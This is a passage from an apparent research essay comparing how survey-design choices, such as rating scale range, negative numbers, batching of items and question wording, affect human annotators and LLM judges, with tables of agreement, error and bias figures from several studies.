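|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.517 | 0.904 | 0.933 |
| 0–10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 0.570 | 0.836 | 0.932 |
| 0–100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.470 | 0.898 | 0.920 |

Li and colleagues conclude that 0–5 is the best range and 0–10 the worst. But raters could give fractional scores on every range, such as 3.7 out of 5, so the experiment compares numeric ranges and doesn't test whether fewer categories are better.

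The result for 0–10 is also odd, since we would expect it to fall between the other two. Much of the drop seems to come from the men, whose ratings were less reliable on that range, while the women's hardly changed. With only six men, one or two who used the range unusually could have caused this. The 0–10 range did best on open-ended answers, the items closest to preference annotation, but there were only 25 of these, so the difference could easily be due to chance.

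*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* had ten newer models rate about 500 sentences for sentiment and another 500 for toxicity. It combined four numeric ranges with three levels of detail in the instructions. Between 10 and 15 people had rated each sentence on a scale from 1 to 7, with every point labeled in words. The researchers converted all the models' scores to the same scale before comparing them with the human averages.

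| Range for the AI judge | Average error, sentiment | Average error, toxicity | Average size of bias, toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 7 | 0.41 | 0.61 | 0.13 |
| −3 to 3 | 0.42 | 0.73 | 0.31 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.11 |

The finer ranges did slightly better, and rounding can explain nearly all of the gain. The judges gave whole numbers on every range except 0 to 1, whereas an average of 10 human ratings can be a fraction such as 4.3. If a judge's errors follow a normal distribution and average 0.33 points on the 0 to 100 range, rounding its scores to whole points from 1 to 7 would raise the average error to about 0.40, close to the observed 0.41. For toxicity, the same calculation gives 0.59, and the observed error is 0.61.

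This also explains much of the apparent conflict with Li and colleagues' results. Their raters could use fractions, so the 0–5 scale lost no precision to rounding. They also changed the range for humans and models together, so a range that people used less reliably would lower agreement even if the models were unaffected. In the later experiment, the human ratings were always on a 1–7 scale, so only the models' behaviour could vary. The tasks and models differed too. Only the 0–100 range was used in both experiments, and it produced close to the highest agreement in each.

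The −3 to 3 range raised toxicity ratings by 0.31 points on average. A harmless sentence should get the lowest score, −3, but a judge may give it a 0 to mean "no toxicity". On the converted 1 to 7 scale, that 0 becomes a 4, three points too high. If this were the only cause, judges would have to make the mistake on about one sentence in ten to produce the average shift. The same range caused no extra bias in ratings of sentiment, which does run from negative to positive. Schwarz and colleagues found that negative numbers have a similar effect on people. More detailed instructions reduced the effect in the models.

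Apart from this problem with negative numbers, the choice of model mattered at least as much as the range. No model was best under every design. GLM-5.3 ranked first in four of the twelve toxicity designs and ninth in two others. Averaging three different models reduced the bias by 35% to 37%, which fits the earlier advice to spend money on raters before scale points.

### The same tweets for people and models

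Reiter and colleagues gave seven models the 3,000 tweets that Kern and colleagues had used. The twelve designs varied whether the model answered the two questions together or separately, saw one tweet or six at a time, and also stated its confidence. As mentioned earlier, median kappa was 0.91 when a design was repeated and 0.76 between designs. Random variation probably explains little of this drop, because the second figure uses each model's most common label from three runs.

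The share of tweets labelled hate speech ranged from 14.5% to 53.0% across combinations of model and design. Showing six tweets at a time lowered the share labelled offensive by an average of 5.9 percentage points. It raised the share labelled hate speech in three models and lowered it in four, so a correction based on one model could make another model's labels worse.

Reiter and colleagues express the total variation as a design effect, the variance of the estimated share divided by the variance from sampling tweets alone. For models, the design effect was 76.7 for offensive language and 110.6 for hate speech, compared with 13 to 15 for people. The model figures exaggerate the contrast because they include differences between the seven models. A fairer comparison uses only the spread between designs that did not ask for confidence.

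| Standard deviation of the share between designs | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive language | 3.3 points | 4.6 points |
| Hate speech | 2.7 points | 5.1 points |

By this measure, models are 1.4 and 1.9 times as sensitive to the design as people. The comparison is still loose. The human versions did not vary how many tweets appeared at once, which had the largest average effect on the models' offensive-language labels. But each human version also had different annotators, so some of the human spread comes from differences between annotators rather than the form.

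A change in format can also affect people and models in opposite directions. Asking both questions together lowered people's offensive-language labels by 6.0 points but raised the models' by 2.7. Testing a form on people therefore can't show how an AI judge will respond to it, and presumably the reverse is true.

Asking a model how confident it is does not solve the problem. A model's stated confidence matched its rate of agreement with itself much more closely than its rate of agreement with a person. Asking for confidence also raised the share of tweets labeled offensive by 2.3 percentage points. Developers who discard low-confidence judgments would therefore keep many that depend on the design.

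### Do AI judges tend to agree?

Acquiescence is harder to find in models because few of the relevant experiments isolate it. In *Old Experience Helps*, Linzhuo Li (2025) had three sizes of the Llama model classify 816 biomedical papers by their main contribution. Li then reordered the options, changed their letters, or asked what was *not* the main contribution. Between 5% and 25% of the labels changed, with fewer changes in the larger models. The models ran at a temperature of zero, which largely removes randomness, so the changes came mostly from the wording and layout.

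A changed answer to the reversed question is weak evidence of a tendency to agree, though. The question contained no statement to accept or reject, and its options became pairs, such as "new finding or new theory". People also make more mistakes when a question contains "not", so the reversed question may have been harder for the models.

*Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) gives an older example that is closer to a leading question. In 2022, Google's PaLM model gave different answers when asked how important religion was in a person's life than when asked how unimportant it was. Newer models may not do this.

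*How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* offers indirect evidence from current models. Its judges were given a question, the correct answer and a model's response, and classified the response as correct or incorrect. They were right 96.5% of the time on average. Wrong responses accepted as correct made up 81% of their errors with brief instructions and 52% with detailed ones. A tendency to answer "correct" would make most errors of this kind, but so would a set of mostly wrong responses, which gives judges more chances to accept one by mistake. The drop with detailed instructions is more informative, although a typical judge made only about 21 errors in 600.

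A better test would copy Schuman and Presser's experiment on crime. Researchers would ask the judge whether a response is accurate in half the runs and whether it is inaccurate in the other half. If the judge says yes to 80% of responses when asked about accuracy and 35% when asked about inaccuracy, the total is 15 points over 100%, which suggests a tendency to agree. The same test would work on annotators.

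### Which survey effects recur

The table compares the survey findings with these experiments. Its last column covers judgments by people or models of how good a model's answer is, rather than labels for tweets and sentences.

| Survey effect | Annotators | AI judges | Judgments of model answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking questions together or separately changes the answers | Yes, but the direction varied | Yes, sometimes in the opposite direction to people | Not tested |
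| Earlier questions and items affect later answers | Yes | Yes, for the order of questions | Not tested |
| Negative numbers change what the labels mean | Not tested | Yes, for toxicity | Not tested |
| The numeric range affects the ratings | Slightly, perhaps by chance | Slightly, largely because of rounding | Tested on few items |
| "Don't know" gives people an easy exit | Little sign of it | Not tested | Not tested |
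| People agree whatever the statement | Not tested | Indirect signs only | Not tested |
| Ratings and comparisons give different results | Unclear | Unclear | Tested, without a repeat of each format |

None of these experiments used preference data to compare scales that label every point with scales that label only the endpoints, or scales that have a midpoint with scales that don't. The survey findings on those two choices therefore still haven't been tested directly in annotation.

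Such a check would not be expensive by developers' standards. Suppose annotators' choices match specialists' 65% of the time with one form and 68% with another. A split-ballot experiment would need about 3,900 judgments per form to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. It would need more if each annotator made many of the judgments, because one person's habits would then affect many judgments.
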